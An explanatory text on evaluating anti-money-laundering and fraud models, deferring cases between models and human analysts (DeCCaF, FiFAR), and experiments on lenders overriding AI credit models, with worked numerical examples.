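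The Dutch Banking Association therefore suggests below-the-line sampling, in which analysts investigate accounts that scored just under the alert threshold. Suppose 20 of the invented bank's 99 missed cases are among the 2,000 accounts just under the threshold. Investigators who review a random 500 of these accounts will find five cases on average, compared with 0.5 if they sampled 500 from all 99,000. Because they reviewed a quarter of the accounts, they multiply by four to estimate 20 missed cases near the threshold, so recall can be no better than about 50/70, or 71%.

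The bank would now know that 100% was wrong, but would still be far from the true 34%, because the other 79 cases have lower scores. To estimate those, it must assume how quickly laundering becomes rarer as scores fall. The association considers this approach promising but in need of further work. The count is also imprecise, because investigators could easily find three or seven cases instead of five, which would change the estimate to 12 or 28. They often review sampled accounts more quickly than real alerts, without contacting the customer, so a "dismissed" label from the sample may be less reliable.

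US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some launderers split larger sums to avoid this, a practice known as smurfing. *Searching for Smurfs* (2025) tested whether launderers also keep their transactions just below banks' alert thresholds and found no evidence of it in real data. A bank with fixed rules that samples only transactions just below its thresholds could miss most of its undetected cases.

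### Unmonitored payments at TD Bank

Below-the-line sampling also misses payments that the system never checks. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, intentionally excluded most of its payments from automatic monitoring, according to court documents reported by Westfair Online. The excluded payments included all domestic ACH transfers (electronic payments between US bank accounts) and most cheques. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion.

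TD Bank did not update its anti-money-laundering programme to address known risks between January 2014 and October 2023. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* attributes this to senior executives prioritising a "flat cost paradigm" and customers' convenience. According to the Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties for Bank Secrecy Act*, laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023. One network gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards to overlook suspicious transactions.

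TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The failure came from people's decisions about what to monitor and how much to spend on it, not from machine learning, and a better model would have received the same 8% of transaction volume. The Bank Secrecy Act, a statute, required the bank to monitor, so that duty does not depend on the 2021 supervisory statement on money-laundering models that US agencies later withdrew.

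### Disagreement, backlogs and bulk closure

Limited budgets also affect the labels of accounts that do raise alerts. One problem is that investigators can disagree without managers noticing. Suppose two investigators review the same 200 alerts. They both report the same 6 and dismiss the same 186, and each reports 4 that the other dismisses. They agree on 96% of the alerts, but on only 6 of the 14 that at least one of them reports.

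Jensen and Iosifidis recommend comparing labels with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The two investigators each report 5% of the alerts, so they would agree on 90.5% (0.05² + 0.95²) even if they chose which ones to report at random. They actually agree on 96%, which is 5.5 of the remaining 9.5 percentage points, so kappa is 5.5/9.5, or 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Calculating kappa requires both investigators to review the same alerts. Their overall reporting rates are a poor guide to how well they agree, since a manager may give one of them the harder cases.

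The Dutch Banking Association wants experienced analysts to re-check a sample of verdicts. This helps catch careless errors, but the second verdict is still an opinion, not proof of laundering.

A backlog skews the labels because staff close easy alerts first. If 100 alerts come in during a month and 5 will eventually lead to reports, staff might close 80 simple ones by the end of the month and still be investigating all 5. A developer who uses only the closed alerts will then have no examples that led to reports, and one who labels every open alert "dismissed" will mislabel those 5. It is safer to wait until staff have finished nearly all the alerts from that month.

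When staff close alerts in bulk, they create labels without investigating. A manager might clear a backlog by dismissing every alert below a certain amount, and the records would look as if staff had found all those customers innocent. A model trained on these records would learn to give small amounts low scores. Developers can avoid this by leaving bulk closures out of the training data, provided the bank records why each alert was closed.

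Some banks now automate part of this work with a triage model, which estimates the chance that an alert will lead to a report. The system closes alerts below a chosen probability. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) found in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* that such a model could remove 80% of false positives and keep over 90% of true positives. Most of these researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud and laundering detection software. At the invented bank, similar results would reduce the 1,000 alerts to about 235 (190 false and 45 true). The bank would lose five correct reports, and true recall would fall from 34% to 30%.

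The Dutch Banking Association describes how both the business and the second line randomly check alerts that were closed automatically. These checks also matter for training, because only the checked alerts have a person's verdict. If the bank labels all automatic closures "dismissed" and retrains the model on them, the model learns from its own earlier output.

### Language models in alert reviews

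Language models can rank customers without being trained on past verdicts. *JevRisk* (2026) tests one that judges whether a customer's activity fits the bank's profile of them, including their occupation. The model achieved an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.830 for a simple count of red flags and 0.898 for an isolation forest, a method that looks for unusual activity. If analysts reviewed the 5% of customers with the highest scores, they would catch an estimated 49.3% of those the bank had rated high-risk, compared with 37.7% using the red-flag count. The test still treated the bank's own ratings as correct, so it can't show whether the model would find launderers the bank had misjudged.

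*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money, and uses a language model to explain each alert to the analyst. Three full-time analysts used it on live alerts for a month. Over 89% of its alerts proved worthwhile, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. The analysts said the explanations drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor.

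This is a large improvement, but the analysts who judged the alerts had also read the model's write-up of the reasons for suspicion. Automation bias could have made them more willing to agree with it, and their verdicts may later become training labels. The bank could test for this bias by having other analysts judge some of the same alerts without the write-up. It would also need to sample accounts without alerts, since a higher share of useful alerts doesn't mean the system misses fewer money mules.

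The Dutch banks say that language processing in their monitoring systems mainly prepares data for other models, and that people still make every decision to file a report. From July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require meaningful human intervention in certain automated decisions, such as refusing a customer or blocking a transaction.

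## Dividing fraud cases between a model and analysts

When a bank has more alerts than its staff can review, it has to choose which cases go to a person and which person gets each one. Feedzai, the fraud-software company behind the alert-triage study above, has worked on this choice with university researchers, using applications for bank accounts. A bank bears the loss if it accepts a fraudster, but refusing an honest applicant may cut that person off from an account and from credit.

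### Review by score band

Score bands are common in fraud work as well as in lending. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online merchant uses them. Its model scores each card payment's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system approves the 82.1% of payments that score under 500 and declines the 3.2% that score above 617. Analysts review the payments in between, plus some that the merchant's own rules pick out. They look at the addresses, the items, the customer's device and the card's history, then approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

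The merchant can widen the band when it hires analysts and narrow it when they leave. But a band is useful only if analysts do better than the model on cases where the model is unsure. A payment may score 560 because the evidence is ambiguous, and an analyst who sees the same evidence may do no better. Using a band also does not account for differences between analysts, who usually receive cases at random.

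### Learning to defer

Deferral means passing a case from the model to a person who is likely to do better on it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on models that decline to answer when they are uncertain. Learning to defer, which dates from 2018, also accounts for how often the person is right and can add a fixed penalty for using the person's time.

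Suppose a model is 70% sure that an application is honest. A score band would send the application to an analyst. Learning to defer would do so only if the analyst is right about such applications more than 70% of the time. It might also send an analyst a case where the model is 90% sure, if that analyst is right about 98% of similar cases.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, explain why banks could not easily use existing methods. Most needed every analyst's verdict on every training case, and treated a missed fraud and a wrong refusal as equally bad. They also largely ignored workload, so an analyst who was the best at everything would get the whole queue.

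Their alternative, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints), has three parts. A classifier estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. A second model, trained on past decisions, uses the application's details and an analyst's identity to estimate the chance that the analyst will decide correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. Alves and colleagues train the classifier on all the cases, including those that analysts will probably take. Some other methods give those cases little weight in training, which causes problems when analysts are away and the classifier has to decide them.

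### Assigning a batch of cases

Let *i* stand for a case in the batch and *j* for whoever decides it, with *j* = 0 for the model and *j* = 1, 2, … for the analysts. Let *r* be the cost of refusing an honest applicant and *f* the cost of accepting a fraudster. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that *j* wrongly refuses case *i*, and *q*ᵢⱼ the probability that *j* misses a fraud in it, the expected error cost is:

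*C*ᵢⱼ = *r* × *p*ᵢⱼ + *f* × *q*ᵢⱼ

Set *a*ᵢⱼ to 1 if *j* decides case *i* and to 0 otherwise, and let *H*ⱼ be the number of cases analyst *j* can handle in the batch. The task is to choose the *a*ᵢⱼ that

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every case, and Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ ≤ *H*ⱼ for every analyst.

The first condition assigns each case to exactly one decider, and the second keeps each analyst within capacity. DeCCaF reaches the same goal slightly differently. It weights costly errors more heavily when training its two models, then uses the solver to maximise the sum of the estimated probabilities of a correct decision.

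In an invented example, a missed fraud costs €1,000 and a wrong refusal €100. Two analysts, Ana and Ben, have time for one case each. The model would accept all three applications, which have a 6%, 9% and 2.5% chance of being fraudulent, so its expected cost on the first is 0.06 × €1,000, or €60. On the second, Ana has a 2% chance of missing a fraud and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, which comes to €20 + €10 = €30. The other figures follow in the same way:

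| | Model | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | €60 | €20 | €25 |
| Case 2 | €90 | €30 | €80 |
| Case 3 | €25 | €15 | €22 |

Ana is the best choice for every case, but she can take only one. A rule that assigns the cases in order, each to the best option still available, would send case 1 to Ana, case 2 to Ben and case 3 to the model, at an expected cost of €125. The cheapest assignment gives case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana, at an expected cost of €80. Ben is almost as good as Ana on case 1 but much worse on case 2, so assigning Ana to case 2 saves more. A score band that sent the two riskiest cases to the analysts at random would cost €102.50 on average.

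With hundreds of cases, there are too many combinations to check every one. Alves and colleagues gave their solver a time limit and found no significant improvement after 60 seconds.

### What is real in the data

*Turning the Tables* (2022) introduced Bank Account Fraud, a public dataset meant to reproduce difficulties of real records, such as rare outcomes and patterns that shift over time. Its developers used a bank's anonymised applications to generate one million artificial ones. In the version that the deferral studies use, 1.1% of the applications are fraudulent.

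*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) contains the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. For each analyst, a program generated decisions by flipping an application's true label with a probability that depended on the application's details and the fraud model's score. Some analysts rely heavily on the model's score ("model-agreeing"), some consider only a few details ("sparse"), and some are more likely to wrongly refuse older customers ("unfair"). The rest are "standard". The analysts' capacities and absences are also simulated.

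The DeCCaF experiments use the same artificial applications, with new teams of nine simulated analysts. In both studies, every application is correctly labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, whereas a real bank rarely learns whether someone it refused was a fraudster.

In *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues report that FiFAR's simulated analysts resemble real experts in how consistent they are and how often they agree. This makes the simulation more credible, but two groups can agree equally often and still make different mistakes. Feedzai (2025) has released the data and the program that creates the analysts, so a bank could adjust the simulation to its own staff.

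### Simulated teams with different skills

In the FiFAR tests, a basic system automatically declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next-highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts reached capacity, and accepted the rest. Two other systems tried to predict each analyst's errors. The greedy version assigned cases one at a time, each to the analyst with the lowest predicted cost, while the optimised version assigned the whole batch together, as in the example above.

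The table shows the weighted total of errors, with each missed fraud counting as 1 and each wrong refusal as a small fraction of 1. These results are for batches of 5,000 cases, with up to half going to analysts. The model alone scored 918.

| Team | Random | Greedy | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 750 | 776 | 768 |
| Standard | 731 | 757 | 777 |
| Model-agreeing | 814 | 905 | 784 |
| Sparse | 764 | 758 | 737 |
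| Unfair | 712 | 712 | 682 |

Every team improved on the model, but for the mixed team, assigning cases at random worked better than either method of matching cases to analysts. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' errors well. Optimised assignment did better than random assignment when all the analysts were model-agreeing, sparse or unfair, perhaps because their errors follow simpler patterns. A bank would therefore need to show that it can predict its analysts' errors before it replaces random assignment.

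The researchers also removed half the analysts from each batch. When people handled half the cases, this raised the cost of optimised assignment to the mixed team from 765–768 to 780–783. When people handled a fifth of the cases, it made no clear difference.

### DeCCaF's results

DeCCaF did better in its own tests. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF then divided these alerts between a classifier and nine analysts, having learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. The researchers set the alert model to flag either 5% or 15% of honest applications and tried three values of λ, the cost of a wrong refusal divided by the cost of a missed fraud (*r*/*f*). At the middle value, 0.057, one missed fraud is as bad as about 18 wrong refusals.

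They ran each of the six combinations 25 times with different training data and capacities. The strongest rival, one-versus-all, trains a separate model for each analyst and moves to the next-best analyst when the best is full. Costs are per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud again counting as 1:

| Honest applications flagged | λ | Refuse all | Classifier only | Random | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
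| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every row, and Alves and colleagues reported an average reduction of 8.4%. But in the first row, its lead over random assignment and one-versus-all was not significant. At the lowest λ, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right worse than random guessing would, so any benefit probably came from choosing well which cases to leave to the classifier.

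In the tests, the classifier and the nine analysts each had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts, so that the researchers could check whether DeCCaF had learned every analyst's habits. A bank would probably let the classifier decide many more alerts, because it costs almost nothing to run, so the bank may not see the savings in the table.

Neither study shows what happens when analysts have too much work. Simulated analysts make errors at the same rate throughout the day and receive no more cases once they reach capacity. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, adds a queue in which alerts can expire before anyone reviews them. Its standard team has six analysts and enough alerts to occupy five. With three analysts, at least 40% of the work would go undone. *PixSim* had to assume that a typical review takes six minutes and that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers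 they review but only 55% of the scams in which criminals talk victims into paying. The paper reports finding no public source for review times.

### Real analysts with scores and explanations

Real analysts may also decide differently when they can see the model's score. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested this with three professional fraud analysts and past payments to an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation alongside both. Each explanation listed the six details that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if away from it. Three programs, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the explanations.

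All the payments came from the review band, and the researchers chose them so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new payments, 15% of which were fraudulent, matching the real rate in the band. They also let the analysts escalate cases.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy (50% fraud) | Time (50% fraud) | Accuracy (15% fraud) | Time (15% fraud) |
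|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s |

In the first experiment, analysts worked faster with the score, but their accuracy fell to barely better than a coin toss. The evidence for this fall is fairly weak (*p* = 0.08, from 200 payments per condition). Analysts caught 36% of frauds with the data alone and 25% with the score. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score was little help because every payment came from the range where the model's predictions were least certain. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

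In the second experiment, which used 500 payments per condition, the score improved accuracy. But an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts under any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the revenue lost to errors. It was 9.5% with the data alone, 8.9% with the score and between 9.7% and 11.6% with explanations. None of these differences was significant.

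The score's clear benefit was speed. In the second experiment, it saved analysts an average of 28 seconds per payment. About 22 of those seconds came from cutting escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, because each escalation added ten minutes to the recorded time. Analysts were slower again with explanations, but more confident. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. Yet they did about as well with explanations made of randomly chosen details.

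Only three analysts took part, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences. Still, the two experiments suggest that an analyst's measured skill depends on the screen and on the mix of cases. DeCCaF can take account of a score that analysts see, but if a bank redesigned the screen, DeCCaF would need to learn from new decisions by the analysts.

### Changing skills and new analysts

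DeCCaF learns from past decisions, so it assumes that analysts will perform as they did before. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises all earlier methods for this assumption and tests deferral with people whose performance varies with workload. Dividing the cases between the model and people still gave better results than leaving them all to either one. However, the workload effects came from the researchers' own benchmark, so a bank would have to measure how quickly its own analysts tire.

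Fraudsters change their methods, which can leave both the classifier and the record of each analyst's skill out of date. Pearson, Alves and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose switching between deferral policies according to how uncertain the models are.

A simpler safeguard is to keep assigning some cases at random. Alves and colleagues recommend this partly out of fairness to staff. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and managers may misjudge the analyst as a result. A random sample gives every analyst a comparable set of cases and also shows whether their skills have changed.

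New analysts have no past decisions for a method to learn from, but two methods from 2026 learn about people as their decisions come in. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) does so while keeping each person within a long-run workload limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested its method on labels that people had given to photographs. The researchers combined the labels into three artificial experts and made each unreliable on some types of image. The method learned to send images to the more suitable experts.

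The amount of past data matters even for an established team. If a method needs nine analysts to judge each of 10,000 training cases, the bank needs 90,000 reviews. DeCCaF needs only the 10,000 reviews the bank would have done anyway, although training it on fewer decisions raised its costs. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of reviews by choosing which experts to ask about each case. With large teams, some methods can also train a classifier that is poor at its own task, according to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026). DeCCaF avoids this because its classifier learns only from the true labels.

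### Estimating the cost of errors

DeCCaF also needs a measure of how bad each kind of error is. The researchers had no cost figures from a bank, so they worked out λ = 0.057 from the score at which their alert model flagged an application. As they acknowledge, a different model would have given a different λ for the same task.

At the online merchant, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that a missed fraud cost three times the value of the payment and a wrong refusal 0.8 times, after allowing for customers who pay another way or never return. This makes λ about 0.27, nearly five times the middle value in the DeCCaF tests. Both values could be right because account opening and card payments are different businesses, but a bank that used the wrong one would send cases to the wrong people. Losses also vary from case to case. DeCCaF can give each case its own cost, but the experiments used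 one figure for each type of error.

### Later tests with real people

Alves and colleagues did not test DeCCaF with a bank's own analysts, and the closest recent evidence comes from other fields. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) used real medical experts' judgements of chest X-rays. A standard method that trains the classifier first and the deferral rule second performed worse on this data than on two other sets of X-rays. Results improved when the model could also give guidance to the expert who received the case. DeCCaF also trains its parts separately, so its results with simulated analysts may overstate how well it would work with real ones.

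*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) has a design that a bank could copy. It randomly divided 167 security analysts into three groups, each of which sorted 25 suspicious emails. One group received the emails in random order. The other two received them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts, but only the first of these saw the verdicts and brief reasons, while the second had no sign that AI was involved. Comparing these two groups separates the effect of seeing a verdict from the effect of a better-ordered queue, which the experiments with three fraud analysts could not do.

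Analysts in the trial who saw verdicts were also told that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The product normally closes emails it judges "not malicious" without review. At 95% accuracy, about 50 of every 1,000 emails closed this way would be malicious.

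## A field experiment on lenders adjusting an AI credit model

The tests of DeCCaF used simulated analysts. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied what real lenders add to a model by giving some of them a tool for changing its recommendations and comparing their results with those of lenders without it.

The lenders were 428 suppliers, not banks. They let their business customers pay for goods later, an arrangement called trade credit, and all used credit scores from Credit2B, a company that pools its members' payment records. A supplier that lets a shop pay in 30 days takes a risk like a bank's, but it usually charges no interest, profits from the sale itself, and may talk to the shop far more often than a bank would.

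### The slider

Credit2B's model is a neural network that predicts whether a company will pay on time. It gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line. Most suppliers had to include this recommendation in the loan paperwork, and some needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it.

The new tool was a slider on the customer's page, initially set to the recommended credit line. Suppliers could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information", and the credit report then showed the new amount.

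The researchers randomly chose about half the suppliers to receive the slider on 30 November 2018. Credit2B promoted it to them with an email, a webinar and a banner on its site, so the experiment tested the slider and its promotion together. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

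Before the launch, both groups lent amounts that differed from the recommendations by about 51% on average. Afterwards, this gap grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend more in total. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent, and a bank that copied this design would have no record of its overrides.

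### Where discretion helped

The main outcome was the share of customers' current balances that became overdue the following month. The researchers also used scores from Experian, a credit bureau whose model does not use Credit2B's lending data. The table shows how both measures changed for suppliers with the slider, compared with suppliers without it. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

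| Customers | Newly overdue (percentage points) | Experian score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0* | +2.8* |
| Listed companies | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| Private, on social media | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| Private, not on social media | −17.8* | +3.9* |
| With few suppliers | −5.1 | +0.5 |
| With many suppliers | +24.9 | −0.8 |

Discretion clearly helped only with private companies that had no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account, about which a model can find little data. Suppliers' notes suggest what they knew about their customers. They had written comments about 17.9% of the customers with large adjustments, compared with 6.2% of those with small ones. One comment mentioned a rumour that a customer had lost its largest client. Another described an email from a customer who was short of cash but promised to pay because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. There were too few comments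 to test which kinds predicted payment.

Late payments seemed to rise among customers with many suppliers, although the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10% level). Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers knowingly took more risk to win business from competitors. Total orders grew faster for suppliers with the slider. The paper reports a difference of 68%, but the estimate is in logarithms and converts to about 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4% to 270%. The order data do not show which customers bought more. The results for customers with few and many suppliers are also hard to reconcile with the overall result, since neither group improved by as much as 13 points.

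The researchers followed payments for only two months, and a bill that is a few days late is much less serious than a default. They did not register their customer groups in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment is good evidence that lenders can improve on a model when they have information the model lacks, but weaker evidence about how much a bank would gain.

### Credit committees in Colombia

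Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, studied the opposite change, in which people who had been deciding without a score received one. BancaMia, a Colombian bank, makes small loans to businesses that have no audited accounts. Its loan officers collect the figures themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then approves or rejects the loan. If the committee cannot decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, both of which are expensive.

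The trial ran for four months in eight branches. As each discussion began, a research assistant randomly assigned the application to one of three groups. In the first, the committee saw no score. In the second, it saw the score at once. In the third, it made a provisional decision knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards. The score came from a statistical model that used only information already in the file.

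| | No score | Score at once | Provisional decision first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average time | 4.7 min | 5.1 min | 5.4 min |
| Loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjusting for differences between applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that scores raised committees' decision rate by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the share of cases left undecided by about 42%. Committees also spent about 46 seconds longer per application, with most of the extra time going to cases that were already slow.

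Most of the improvement came before committees saw the score. By then, the share of cases with a provisional decision was already 3.9 percentage points higher than in the group without scores, three-quarters of the eventual 5.2-point increase. Committees almost never changed these decisions after seeing the score. Expecting a score seems to have made them work harder, perhaps because the branch manager could use it to check their reasoning or because it could help them defend a decision that went wrong. The researchers could not determine which.

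This differs from the first experiment with fraud analysts, who worked faster and apparently less accurately when they saw a score. The extra time does not prove that the lenders' judgement was better, and default rates in the trial did not differ significantly. The researchers also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones and found that the share of loans that defaulted was 1.2 percentage points lower in the trial branches, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

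The trial probably understates the effect on decisions. By the third month, committees reached decisions just as often without a score as with one, apparently because they had learned to estimate it. The trial also provides little evidence about refusals, because officers had already screened out weak applicants and committees without scores rejected only 0.3% of the cases they decided.

A bank could ask underwriters to record a provisional decision before they see the score, so that it knows what they thought before the model could influence them. In the Colombian experiment, this step added about 17 seconds per application, a difference that was not statistically significant.

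### Recent studies of loan officers and models

Newer field studies disagree about whether people improve on machine-learning models. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans underwritten by an algorithm had 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which banks often send to a person. However, the experiment compared people and the algorithm working separately, so it does not show how well people do when they review an algorithm's advice.

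Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers who received advice from an AI credit model. A small-business lender in China automated its lending decisions in 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023. The model recommends whether to lend and on what terms, and an officer interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding. The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 60.9% of them.

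Officers' average effect on profit was close to zero. The paper's introduction reports a positive effect, but its detailed results show an average loss of 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers improved on the model in 52% of cases, but a few very bad decisions pulled the average down. Officers added more value when they used information from outside the model, such as a relative's willingness to help with payments. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at peak hours or around a holiday.

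After the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans in July 2024, conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and distrust of the model did more. These comparisons depend on an estimate of what the lender would have earned by using the model alone. To make this estimate, Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have repaid in the same pattern on the model's terms, usually a smaller loan at a higher interest rate.

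Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from correcting a small number of mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree, especially when those reasons contradicted each other.

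Explanations alone may not be enough to help people improve on a model's lending decisions. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators had fewer defaults than the machine only when they had both explanations and extensive information about the applicant. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* offers a possible reason. A machine-learning model was much better than loan officers at using hard data, but officers used warning signs in the data, such as large jumps in cash flow, to decide what else to ask.

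People may also improve on an algorithm's predictions without having new information. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, used data from 2007 to 2020 on LendingClub, a US lending platform that randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Reviewers raised interest rates, and their changes predicted defaults that the algorithm's rates did not. Woo and colleagues believe that reviewers interpreted the same data differently from the algorithm, and raised some rates only out of caution.

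### Measuring overrides

Since the studies disagree, a bank has to measure its own overrides. It calculates low-side overrides as a share of applicants below the cutoff, and high-side overrides as a share of those at or above it. Suppose the invented bank with a cutoff of 640 receives 10,000 applications, 4,000 of them below the cutoff. Staff approve 200 of these and refuse 300 of the other 6,000, so both override rates are 5%. The bank needs to use the same denominator every time, because dividing the low-side overrides by all 5,900 approvals would give 3.4% instead.

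A low override rate may mean that the model is good, or that reviewers follow its advice even when that advice is biased. If officers change the inputs until an applicant passes, as they did at the German bank, no override is recorded.

Staff should also give each override a reason code, a standard label such as "higher income verified" or "arrears caused by illness". The bank can then compare default rates by reason and stop accepting reasons that do not predict repayment. Separate codes for fixed policy rules and personal judgement show which refusals were the underwriter's choice. The codes help little if staff usually pick "other".

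Next, the bank compares the overridden loans with similar loans just above the cutoff. Suppose 22 of the 200 overridden loans default, or 11%, compared with 9% of loans that scored 640 to 654. The overridden loans were likely to do worse because the applicants had lower scores, so the bank's break-even default rate is a more useful benchmark. If the bank gains $600 on a good loan and loses $5,400 on a bad one, it breaks even at a 10% default rate. At 11%, it loses $12,000 on the 200 loans.

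Even this result could be due to chance. With 200 loans, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 7% to 15%. The bank would need about 3,800 such loans to reduce the margin to one point.

### Why refusals are harder to judge

The bank can eventually see whether its low-side approvals are repaid, but it can't see whether its high-side refusals would have been, a problem known as selective labels. The table also shows two possibilities for the 300 high-side refusals.

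| | Low-side approvals | Refusals, if staff judged well | Refusals, if staff judged badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Would default | 22 | 60 | 15 |
| Would repay | 178 | 240 | 285 |
| Outcomes the bank sees | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of overrides on profit | −$12,000 | +$180,000 | −$90,000 |

If staff judged well, they avoided $324,000 in losses and gave up $144,000 in gains. If they judged badly, they avoided only $81,000 and gave up $171,000. The bank's records are identical in both cases, so managers who look only at observed defaults could criticise staff for the approvals and never notice the more costly refusals.

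Costello and colleagues similarly could not see which customers the suppliers had refused, so in one check they counted customers who disappeared from the data as refused, although some may simply have stopped ordering.

The bank could approve a random tenth of its high-side refusals, or 30 loans, and track how many default. It would expect six defaults if staff had judged well and one or two if they had not. The test would cost about $18,000 if staff were right and earn about $9,000 if they were wrong. Checking credit bureau records for whether refused applicants repaid other lenders would be cheaper, but those loans may have had different terms, and some applicants will not have borrowed elsewhere.

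### Retraining on overrides

A bank can use overrides to improve its model, but the result depends on what it uses as the training label. When staff approve a loan that the model scored below the cutoff (a low-side override), the bank can observe whether the borrower repays, in a range of scores where it otherwise has little data. Because staff hand-picked these borrowers, though, their repayment data can still bias the model.

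Suppose 1,000 people scored between 625 and 639, and underwriters approved the 200 who had a relative willing to help with payments. The underwriters chose well, since only 12 of the 200 (6%) default, while 108 of the other 800 (13.5%) would have. But if the model has no information about relatives, it estimates a 6% default rate for everyone in this range. The bank then automatically approves the next 1,000 similar applicants, expecting 60 defaults and a profit of $240,000. Instead, 120 default and the bank loses $120,000.

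Recording the relative's support as an input would help, provided the bank also collects it from applicants whom underwriters don't interview. Otherwise, the model cannot distinguish applicants who have no support from those who were never asked.

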